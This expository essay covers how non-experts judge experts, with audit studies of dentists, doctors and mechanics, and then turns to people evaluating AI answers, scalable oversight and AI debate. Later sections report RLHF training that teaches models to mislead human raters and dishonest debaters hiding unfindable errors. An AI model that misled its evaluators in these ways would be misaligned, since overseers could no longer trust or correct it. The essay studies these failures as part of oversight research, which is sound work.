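The buyer of a credence good may never learn whether it was what they needed, whereas a shopper can judge a shirt before buying it and a meal after eating it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011) gives medical treatment, repairs and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city as examples. The seller usually diagnoses the problem as well as fixing it, and so can sell the buyer more than they need.

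Suppose one dentist fills only teeth that need it, while another also fills healthy ones. The patient's teeth are equally likely to feel fine afterward with either dentist, so a good result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even twenty good results don't help the patient tell which kind of dentist they have. Undertreatment is easier to notice, because a neglected tooth eventually hurts. But many illnesses clear up without treatment and others get worse despite it, so a patient may credit a doctor who did nothing useful or blame one who treated them correctly.

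The economist Henry Schneider tested whether experts' fear of losing regular customers protects buyers. He took a car with known defects to a series of garages, sometimes posing as someone about to move away. In results published in 2012, mechanics often missed necessary repairs and recommended unnecessary ones, and the prospect of repeat business made little difference to what they recommended. They had little reason to worry about their reputations if customers couldn't tell good advice from bad.

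### What patients' ratings measure

Patients can judge some parts of their care directly, such as whether a doctor listened to them. *Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care* (Chang et al., 2006) tested whether patients' ratings also reflect the technical quality of their care. The study used medical records and interviews to check the care of 236 vulnerable older people against 207 quality indicators for 22 conditions. These patients rated their care about 9 out of 10 on average but had received only 55% of the care that experts recommend (RAND, 2006). Ratings were higher among patients whose doctors communicated well, but not significantly higher among those who received better technical care.

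Most ratings were near the top of the scale, so a study of this size could have missed a weak correlation. But the patients were probably overlooking something important, because patients notice when a doctor is rude but not when the doctor forgets to order a test. *Quality of care is associated with survival in vulnerable older patients* followed 372 similar people and found that those who had received more of the recommended care were more likely to be alive three years later.

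Online ratings have similar limits. In 2018, Timothy Daskivich and colleagues compared 78 specialists' ratings on five websites with measures of their performance at work and found no significant association. On Yelp, however, Yiwei Chen and Stephanie Lee found that doctors with higher ratings did better on some measures of clinical quality, even though reviews mostly described their manner and service. Ratings are also often scarce. When Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) looked up 180 Swiss dentists on Google for *Health Services as Credence Goods*, 61% had no ratings and 90% had fewer than three. Without ratings, patients may judge by the waiting room. Gottschalk and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which people who saw slides of doctors' waiting rooms expected better care where the rooms were light and well furnished.

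Ratings of whole hospitals seem more informative. Seth Glickman and colleagues reported in 2010 that, among 25 US hospitals, those with more satisfied patients had lower death rates after heart attacks, even after allowing for how closely the hospitals followed treatment guidelines. Felix Greaves and colleagues found in 2012 that English hospitals with better online ratings had lower death rates and fewer readmissions.

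Averaging may explain part of the difference. Suppose a hospital's quality accounts for only 1% of the variation in individual ratings, and patients' personal tastes account for the rest. One patient's rating would then have a correlation of just 0.1 with quality, but the average of 300 ratings would have a correlation of about 0.87, because the differences in taste would mostly cancel out. Averaging would not remove the effect of something all of a hospital's patients experience, such as friendly nurses. A rich hospital might also afford both pleasant rooms and better intensive care. Its ratings would then be a useful cue to the quality of its medicine even if patients had noticed only the rooms, though the cue would become less useful if poorly run hospitals improved their rooms too.

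More satisfied patients can have worse outcomes. Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied nearly 52,000 American adults and reported in 2012 that the most satisfied quarter spent more on prescription drugs and were 26% more likely to die during the follow-up than the least satisfied quarter. Some doctors may please patients by giving them treatment they want but don't need. But seriously ill people may also come to know and like their doctors better, and researchers can adjust only for the illness recorded in their data.

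Patients seldom use track records, which Goldman thought might be the best kind of evidence. Pennsylvania published a guide to death rates from heart surgery. In a survey of 474 people who had undergone the surgery, reported by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein in 1998, only 12% had known about the guide before their operation. Fewer than 1% knew their surgeon's or hospital's rating and said that it had substantially influenced their choice. David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that publishing death rates had led surgeons to avoid sicker patients, so a surgeon's good record may partly reflect whom the surgeon turned away.

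### Degrees and effort

In parts of rural India, patients can choose between doctors and people who practice medicine without a degree. Das, Holla and colleagues (2012) surveyed a sample of providers in rural Madhya Pradesh for *In urban and rural India*, and 67% said they had no medical qualifications.

In a larger study, *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery* (2016), Das, Holla and colleagues sent trained actors to clinics to describe the symptoms of one of three illnesses. The researchers had chosen the illnesses, so they knew the correct treatments. Different providers saw the same cases, so differences in their care could not be due to some having sicker patients.

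Most private providers had no medical qualifications, yet they completed more of a checklist of questions and examinations than public providers did, and they recommended the correct treatment equally often. Care was poor in both sectors. According to Gottschalk and colleagues' summary of the study, 70% of providers gave unnecessary treatment.

The two groups also had different incentives, so this doesn't mean that medical training is useless. A private provider loses income when patients leave, while a public doctor earns the same salary either way. Das and colleagues could separate training from incentives because some doctors worked in both sectors. These doctors did better on every measure of quality in their private clinics, so a degree shows that a doctor was trained but not how much effort they will make.

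Private providers who charged more completed more of the checklist and gave the correct treatment more often, but they also gave more unnecessary treatment. A patient who could not tell correct treatment from unnecessary treatment would see only that the doctor did a lot.

When all the experts have degrees, where they earned them may reveal little about the quality of their work. Gottschalk and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which doctors from a top-ranked institution spent less on treatment than doctors from a lower-ranked one, but the two groups' patients did about equally well. In 2017, Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues compared older hospital patients treated by doctors who had trained inside and outside the United States. Within 30 days, 11.2% of the foreign graduates' patients had died, compared with 11.6% of the US graduates' patients. The difference is small, but patients who avoided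 doctors with foreign degrees would have chosen the group whose patients died slightly more often.

### Doctors who sound sure

Ashley Meyer, a cognitive psychologist, and her colleagues tested whether doctors become less confident when they are likely to be wrong. They asked 118 physicians to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) describes the design, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* gives the results:

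| | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder cases | 5.8% | 6.4 |

Accuracy fell by nearly 90%, while confidence fell by less than one point. A confidence rating of 6.4 is far too high for an accuracy of 6%, even if the rating doesn't correspond exactly to a 64% probability. A patient who used the confidence heuristic would have had almost no warning that the diagnosis was likely to be wrong. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so they were less likely to discover their mistakes.

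Meyer and her colleagues chose some cases for their difficulty, so the results don't mean that doctors misdiagnose most of their patients. A doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient, consult a colleague or wait to see what happens. But the physicians in the study had no patient to reassure when they rated their confidence, so they probably weren't just feigning it.

Doctors who recognize their uncertainty have reasons to hide it. In a 2018 experiment by Viraj Bhise, Meyer and others, 71 parents read about a doctor who was unsure what was wrong with a child. Parents trusted the doctor less, and thought them less competent, when the doctor openly admitted not knowing than when they listed several possible diagnoses or named the most likely one. This resembles Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people dislike "I am not sure" but accept a forecast that includes a range. A doctor can therefore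 be honest about uncertainty without losing much trust by describing the possibilities. But patients who react badly when a doctor plainly admits not knowing will tend to end up with doctors who don't admit it.

### A tooth that needed no filling

Gottschalk and colleagues sent the same patient to 180 randomly selected dentists around Zurich. The patient was a man in his twenties with slight decay that had not gone deeper than the enamel. Swiss guidelines advised against a filling, as did four dentists who examined him for the researchers. He took the same X-ray to each dentist and asked for a checkup.

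Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. They each proposed between one and six, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550), and together they proposed filling at least 13 different teeth. Patients normally see only one estimate, so they would not notice this worrying disagreement.

The researchers also varied how the man presented himself. On half of the visits he wore a good suit and an expensive watch and said he worked at a bank, and on the other half he wore cheap clothes and said he was a student on an internship. In each role, he mentioned on half of the visits that he had sent his X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions and was waiting for a reply. Each percentage in the table is based on 45 visits.

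| Share of dentists who recommended a filling | No mention of the website | Mentioned the website |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed as a student | 38% | 27% |
| Dressed as a bank employee | 20% | 27% |

The man's clothes mattered when he didn't mention the website, which they should not have if every unnecessary filling had been an honest mistake. The gap was only eight visits, though, so chance may account for some of it. Dentists who recommended fillings could also offer an appointment sooner, in 6.2 working days on average compared with 9.8 for the others. This fits the theory that dentists with too few patients recommend unnecessary treatment to fill their time. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that dentists who diagnose badly attract fewer patients.

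Mentioning the website had no significant effect, but buyers who seemed informed have been treated better in other settings. In Chinese hospitals where doctors profited from prescriptions, test patients who showed that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics received them 39% of the time, compared with 64% for other patients. In Greece, taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. Buyers can learn in advance that antibiotics don't cure flu, or how to get across a city, because these facts are the same for everyone. No general rule would have told the man whether his tooth needed a filling, and a dentist who disagreed with the website could say that it had missed something.

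Some visible signs predicted overtreatment, but not ones that patients would be likely to use. Swiss dentists must display their price level, but only 39% did. Those who complied were at least 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling, perhaps because dentists who follow one rule tend to follow others. An informative website was no reassurance, since among dentists who had one, 43% of the more recently licensed recommended fillings, compared with 15% of those licensed longer. This may be because newer dentists were still trying to build up a practice. The study examined many characteristics of the dentists, so other studies should confirm these patterns before patients use them to choose a dentist.

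A second opinion would help more. Suppose that 100 patients with teeth like this man's visit a dentist, and that 25 of them need a filling. If dentists recommend a filling to everyone who needs one and to 28% of those who don't, they will recommend one to 46 patients, 21 of whom don't need it. If all 46 then see a second dentist, 15 of the 21 will learn that they don't need a filling. The second visits cost about 4,300 francs at the study's average fee of 93 francs, but they save the patients about 8,000 francs in fillings. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a second opinion is worth paying for as long as fewer than 47% of such patients need a filling.

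The calculation assumes that dentists never overlook a tooth that needs treatment, so a single "no" means the tooth is fine. If they sometimes do, a patient whose dentists disagree can't tell which one is right, like a juror who hears two toxicologists disagree. The experiment could not measure how often dentists overlook problems, because it would have been unethical to leave a test patient's real problem untreated. It also involved only one man's teeth, so 28% is not an estimate of how often dentists overtreat in general.

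### When the patient is a doctor

If patients are vulnerable because they lack medical knowledge, doctors should get better care when they are patients. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) tested this with records of first births in California from 1996 to 2005. It compared 3,286 mothers who were physicians with more than half a million other mothers from families in which at least one parent had a college degree. In most hospitals, obstetricians earned several hundred dollars more for a cesarean than for a vaginal birth. About 15% of births took place in hospitals owned by a health insurer, which paid its doctors mostly by salary and saved money when they performed fewer cesareans.

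| Share of births by cesarean | Most hospitals | Insurer-owned hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Physician-mothers | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| Other mothers | 29.1% | 26.1% |

After adjusting for age, health and other differences, Johnson and Rehavi found that physicians in most hospitals were about 7% less likely than other mothers to have a cesarean. The whole difference came from cesareans that doctors chose after labor began, when guidelines are vague and a patient has no time to get a second opinion. Other mothers had adjusted cesarean rates almost five percentage points lower in the insurer's hospitals than elsewhere, while physicians' rates were about the same in both. The insurer's hospitals had only 520 physician-mothers, so the estimate for that group is imprecise. Still, the pattern suggests that financial incentives affected the care of ordinary patients but not of those who could question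 a recommendation.

Physician-mothers also had fewer infections and serious tears in most hospitals, and their babies had fewer injuries, so they were not avoiding surgery by taking greater risks. But they may have received better care for reasons other than their knowledge. In a survey described in Chief Healthcare Executive's *Doctors treating doctors, and the risk of ‘VIP syndrome’*, most doctors said physician patients got care more quickly, and about half said they spent more time with these patients. Physicians may also be better at preventing infections at home.

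Johnson and Rehavi's best evidence that knowledge matters comes from Texas, where they could identify many physicians' specialties. Mothers who were physicians in specialties relevant to childbirth had cesarean rates about four percentage points lower than non-physicians, compared with about one point lower for other physicians. If obstetricians were simply deferring to fellow doctors, a psychiatrist should have benefited as much as a surgeon. But the relevant group included anesthesiologists and pediatricians, who work alongside obstetricians and may get special treatment from people they know.

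In a 2021 study, Michael Frakes, Jonathan Gruber and Anupam Jena used records from the US military's health system to compare the care that physicians received as patients with the care that similar non-physicians received. They looked at both care that guidelines recommend and care that guidelines discourage, and found that physicians' care followed the guidelines only slightly more closely. The Hospitalist quotes their suggestion that even almost fully informed patients remain "generally deferential" to the doctors who treat them.

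The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. A 7% reduction in cesareans is about two fewer operations per 100 births, which is also a modest benefit from years of medical training. Medical knowledge may matter more when the treating doctor gains financially from one option, as most of the California obstetricians did. Neither study could assign medical knowledge at random, and people who become doctors differ from other patients in ways that records don't capture.

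Knowledge has larger effects when people can act on it without having to persuade anyone. Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues found in 2015 that pharmacists bought a national brand of headache remedy only 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average shopper, because they knew that the cheaper store brand contained the same drug. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson reported in 2008 that real estate agents left their own homes on the market about ten days longer than their clients' homes and sold them for nearly 4% more. By contrast, a physician in labor still depends on the obstetrician to tell her how the baby is doing, and may have only minutes to disagree.

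## People judging the claims of a single AI system

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has much the same problem as a patient with a new doctor, but with fewer cues. A chatbot has no degree or clinic to judge it by, and it can write just as fluently when it is wrong. But researchers can more easily measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers come from AI rather than doctors, because they can give a system questions with known answers, record its mistakes and see whether people notice them.

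### What evaluators respond to

Language models assign probabilities to the words they might produce, so researchers can often measure how strongly a model favored its answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information reaches users. In its first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

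The researchers measured discrimination by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who guessed would score 50%. Carla, the imaginary novice who accepted 80% of correct claims and 20% of incorrect ones, would score about 88%.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
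| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

People did only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt. On the exam questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. But this choice of questions would not stop people from telling right answers from wrong ones.

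In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Stated doubt lowered people's confidence in the model's answers. In cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence better matched the model's accuracy. People can therefore use honest expressions of doubt to judge answers. These expressions did not help them answer the exam questions, since someone can know that an answer is probably wrong without knowing the right one.

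These models are now old, but newer work also suggests that explanations can mislead. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), when people read a summary of the model's reasoning, 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 42% when they read the full reasoning. The share was lowest when they read points for and against an answer together.

### Medical advice

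Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer patients' questions that doctors had already answered on a health website. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers. In one experiment, 96 laypeople judged answers without knowing who had written them. They considered 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. If the low-accuracy answers count as incorrect claims, the laypeople's *d′* was about 0.5, compared with Carla's 1.7. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the high-accuracy advice.

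The accuracy ratings may be biased. When physicians knew which answers came from an AI, they rated those answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers. Physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. The physicians who sorted the AI's answers apparently knew the source, so they may have rated some of the "low accuracy" answers too low.

People were much better at telling accurate advice from inaccurate advice in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The researchers showed 115 people 15 pieces of chatbot advice about common problems such as heartburn and chest pain. On average, 75% agreed that accurate advice was accurate, and 23% said the same of inaccurate advice, which gives a *d′* of about 1.4. Whether the chatbot's wording was confident or tentative made little difference, perhaps because people generally thought it sounded confident either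 way.

The two studies may have found different results because they used different kinds of mistakes. Shekar and colleagues used errors that a model made while trying to answer correctly. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI system deliberately write inaccurate advice about symptoms many people have had, and such errors may be easier to spot. Even so, 36% accepted the inaccurate advice about a headache with visual disturbance, compared with 11% for heartburn. The researchers decided which advice was accurate without asking clinicians, so these figures are also uncertain.

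People also judge medical advice by whether it fits what they already believe. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told 1,502 American adults that advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found the human nurse's advice the most credible, but they found accurate advice less credible when it was counterintuitive, such as advice to treat chest discomfort as acid reflux when other facts made a heart attack unlikely. This effect was about as large as the effect of the source, and sometimes larger. People may therefore be least willing to believe a better-informed system when it corrects them.

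### A model that is usually right

In many experiments on supervising AI, researchers make the system argue for the wrong answer half the time, so participants have no reason to defer to it. Real evaluators, however, often know that a system is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can find the mistakes of such a system.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned a chatbot and answered again. The researchers told them that the chatbot was usually but not always right. Before the experiment, the chatbot had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when asked directly.

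Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after using the chatbot. If they had copied the model's original answers, they would have been right 75% of the time. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was originally wrong. But their overall accuracy implies that they also failed to accept about 100 of its 576 right answers, so they lost more right answers by doubting the model than they gained.

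Even the 72 successes overstate how well participants detected errors. In 20 of them, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to believe it. In 40 others, participants caught the chatbot contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. Looking for contradictions is sensible, but it would fail against a system that was wrong without contradicting itself.

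Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They shifted less toward its original answer than the other participants did, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had not planned the comparison for wrong answers, so that result needs to be tested in another study.

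In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that a person should add an AI system's verdict to their other reasons, even when the system reliably outperforms them. Lange rejects the view that the verdict should replace those reasons because giving them any weight will make the person less accurate. According to Lange, a user should normally defer, but reconsider if the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, the system has a pattern of errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably overlooked.

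Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study would have scored slightly higher on average if they had always deferred to the AI system. But an evaluator who always defers is useless as a supervisor because she catches no errors. A test of supervision therefore has to report people's accuracy when the system is wrong as well as their overall accuracy.

### Research that strengthened mistakes

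The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on the same subjects. For each question, they gave an initial probability, a second after reading GPT-4's answer and explanation, and a third after searching the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

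The list of suggested questions did not help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, and the others were right 74% of the time. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful in guiding a non-expert's research.

After searching, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what one already believes. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims and its conclusion depends on the only false one. Someone who checks five claims at random has a 50% chance of missing the false one. They would then find that all five are true, which gives them more reason to trust the answer.

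The study provides weaker evidence that reading the AI's answer made people less accurate. Ten other people who searched the web without seeing the answer were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Because the group was so small, these results mainly show that some people are far better at this kind of research than others.

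### Why earlier results looked better

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported more encouraging results. People who could question a model did better than either people alone or the model alone, on both exam questions and questions about long texts. This seemed to show that people could get reliable answers from an unreliable system by questioning it.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for the results on the exam questions. People may have used their own knowledge when they had it and copied the model when they didn't. Suppose a woman knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, so she gets 55% right alone. A model gets 70% right both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't. If she copies it only when she doesn't know the answer, she will get 82% right (40% + 0.7 × 60%) without evaluating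 any of its arguments.

The advantage disappears if a later model knows everything she does. If that model gets 90% of the questions right, including all the ones she can answer, she will also get 90% by following the same strategy, which is no better than the model alone.

The evidence for this explanation is the length of the conversations. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer to an exam question and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model helped people find its mistakes, longer conversations might lead to better answers. But people probably ask more about difficult questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning was useless. On the questions about long texts, the number of messages made no difference.

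### Training on approval

An evaluator's mistakes matter more when developers use her ratings to train the system. Suppose she can check the answers to 60 of 100 questions and prefers longer answers on the other 40. Training will reward correct answers on the first 60 questions and long ones on the rest. If the system can't tell which questions she can check, it may learn to write longer answers to all of them. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest longer answers would make people more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

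Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but shared biases do not. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests ways developers could reduce these systematic errors, including giving more weight to ratings that evaluators are confident about and letting evaluators discuss their ratings. Weighting by confidence helps only if evaluators are more confident when they are right, and Recchia and colleagues' second study shows how research can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

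Early evidence that this happens in practice includes *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which found that training a model on approval could make people more likely to accept its answers without making the answers more correct. Rewarding the model only for correct answers improved correctness, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On one task, the training did not reward good explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure about the model's answers. A developer who looked only at approval might have rejected the more accurate model.

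Later attempts to help evaluators have had limited success. Neither of Recchia and colleagues' methods improved overall accuracy. Researchers have proposed many other methods for scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using these methods in production.

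### When several models agree

An evaluator who can't check an answer might ask several other models about it. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. People often overlook shared sources when human experts agree, and the connections between AI models are even harder to see. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and gone through similar training.

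Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by having models choose the better of two responses when the right choice was known. They then calculated how closely the models' errors were correlated. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much independent information as

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

models whose errors are unrelated. The main panel had ten members, made up of five small models that each used two different sets of instructions. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

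More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent models.

By Goldman's method for weighing a second opinion, agreement between two models is much weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. If two models are each right 92% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the odds that a choice they agree on is right are about 132 to 1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, and the odds fall to about 19 to 1. The odds for a single model are 11.5 to 1, so the second model's agreement multiplies them by about 1.6, roughly as much as agreement from the colleague who checked an expert's work in the earlier example.

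Adding weaker models to a panel adds independent information but can also add mistakes. A panel of six leading models and five small ones provided as much independent information as 3.8 independent models would, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found even more overlap among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time.

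All nine models agreed on 319 items but were wrong on 29 of them. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. However, Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer from 100 people. Some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, so the figures are probably weaker evidence about questions of fact.

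### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, people can sometimes check an AI system's claims without trusting the system. The system writes its proof in a formal language, and a separate program called a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the rules. How confident or fluent the system sounds doesn't affect the result. The checker doesn't need to be as good at mathematics as the system, because checking a step is much easier than finding it. A reader who can't follow the proof still has excellent reason to believe that the formal statement is true.

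The reader still has to know whether the formal statement is the one she wanted proved. Suppose she asks for a program that sorts lists, with a proof that it works, and the system proves that the program's output is always in order. The same would be true of a program that always returned an empty list, because an empty list is never out of order. The proof would be correct, but the statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A novice can see this gap, but in advanced mathematics she may need to understand dozens of technical definitions to find a similar one.

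In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure form of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The computer check establishes that the reasoning is valid, but people who know the subject must still judge whether the formal definitions describe the theory that physicists mean.

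A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit, a problem that a proof checker could not have detected. The proof also answers only half of a famous prize problem. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that the other half, about a property called the mass gap, was still open in late November. Someone who knew only that a computer had approved a "Yang–Mills proof" could easily have thought the whole problem was solved.

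STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. The organizers want to know whether authors understand their own papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

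This gives reviewers someone who should be able to explain what a theorem means and why it answers the original question. But a video is a weaker test than a conversation, because the author can rehearse it and nobody can interrupt with a question. Reviewers know the field, so they are better able than jurors to notice when a smooth explanation leaves out the difficult part.

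## People judging debates between AI systems

A person who questions a single AI system has to find its mistakes alone. If a second system has a reason to look for them too, the person may only have to decide which system is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate. Two copies of a system answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human evaluator decides which copy gave the most useful true information, and the training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

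### The proposal and its central assumption

Suppose a traveler asks two AI debaters where to go on vacation. One recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler didn't have to think of passports herself, because each debater had a reason to mention what the other had left out.

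The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose, and training should make the system honest. Irving and colleagues say experiments have to establish whether it is true in a given setting.

In some mathematical debates, the assumption holds exactly. Suppose a debater says how many prime numbers there are below a million, which is too many for the evaluator to count. The debater also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debater then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions, only one number is left, and the evaluator checks whether it is prime.

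Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. An evaluator who can do only quick calculations and hears from one system can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If she instead hears a perfectly played debate, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for debates in front of people.

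The original proposal for AI debate compares it to a trial, where experts explain evidence to judges and jurors who lack their knowledge. But a party's expert in a trial has to support that party, while debaters may choose any answer, even the same one. A debater can also lose because of one misleading statement, even if the rest of its case is convincing. Both debaters are copies of one system, so neither side can have a better expert. Most later experiments were more like trials because they assigned each debater a side.

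### Errors that nobody can locate

The debate about prime numbers works only if the opponent knows which half of the range contains the error. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people about physics questions, Barnes and Christiano found that the opponent often could not locate the error. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

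For example, a number hundreds of digits long may be the product of two large primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value *X*, and none between *X* and the number's square root. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor.

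An evaluator might see through this example, because the honest debater can explain why the quick test is reliable. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because honest arguments were long too, and a dishonest debater could object that they must contain a mistake somewhere. An evaluator who checks only a few steps will probably find nothing wrong in either an honest or a dishonest argument.

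Debate may also fail to bring out knowledge that doesn't come from step-by-step reasoning. A doctor who has seen hundreds of similar rashes may be rightly confident in a diagnosis but unable to write down an argument that a patient could check. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably confident about far more questions than they could settle with such an argument. An AI system that has learned patterns from enormous amounts of data may have a lot of knowledge like the doctor's.

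*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One debater still breaks the argument into steps, but the opponent estimates the probability that each step is true instead of having to name the false one. The case for this method is mathematical, and people might still find such a debate hard to follow.

### Early experiments with hidden texts

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer difficult questions about a text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a story that the judge was not allowed to read. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single assigned answer, right or wrong. Debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies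 of GPT-4.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again hiding the story from the judges. Judges reached the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive, and human judges were more accurate than AI judges.

Hiding the texts from evaluators probably made debate look more useful than it would be for most expert questions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the evaluator can read the text, which suggests that the debaters were helping partly by finding evidence for her. A good quotation can be all an evaluator needs to answer a question about a story, but it would help a juror much less with evidence like the mouse studies in *Joiner*.

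### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people already had strong opinions about. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of those views. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less effectively than surgical masks. The researchers knew the answers because experts had checked the claims against scientific papers.

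In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In each consultancy session, one copy argued for a single answer, which was right in about half the sessions. The table shows how often participants were right before and after a session, based on 448 sessions of each kind.

| Participants | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
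|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

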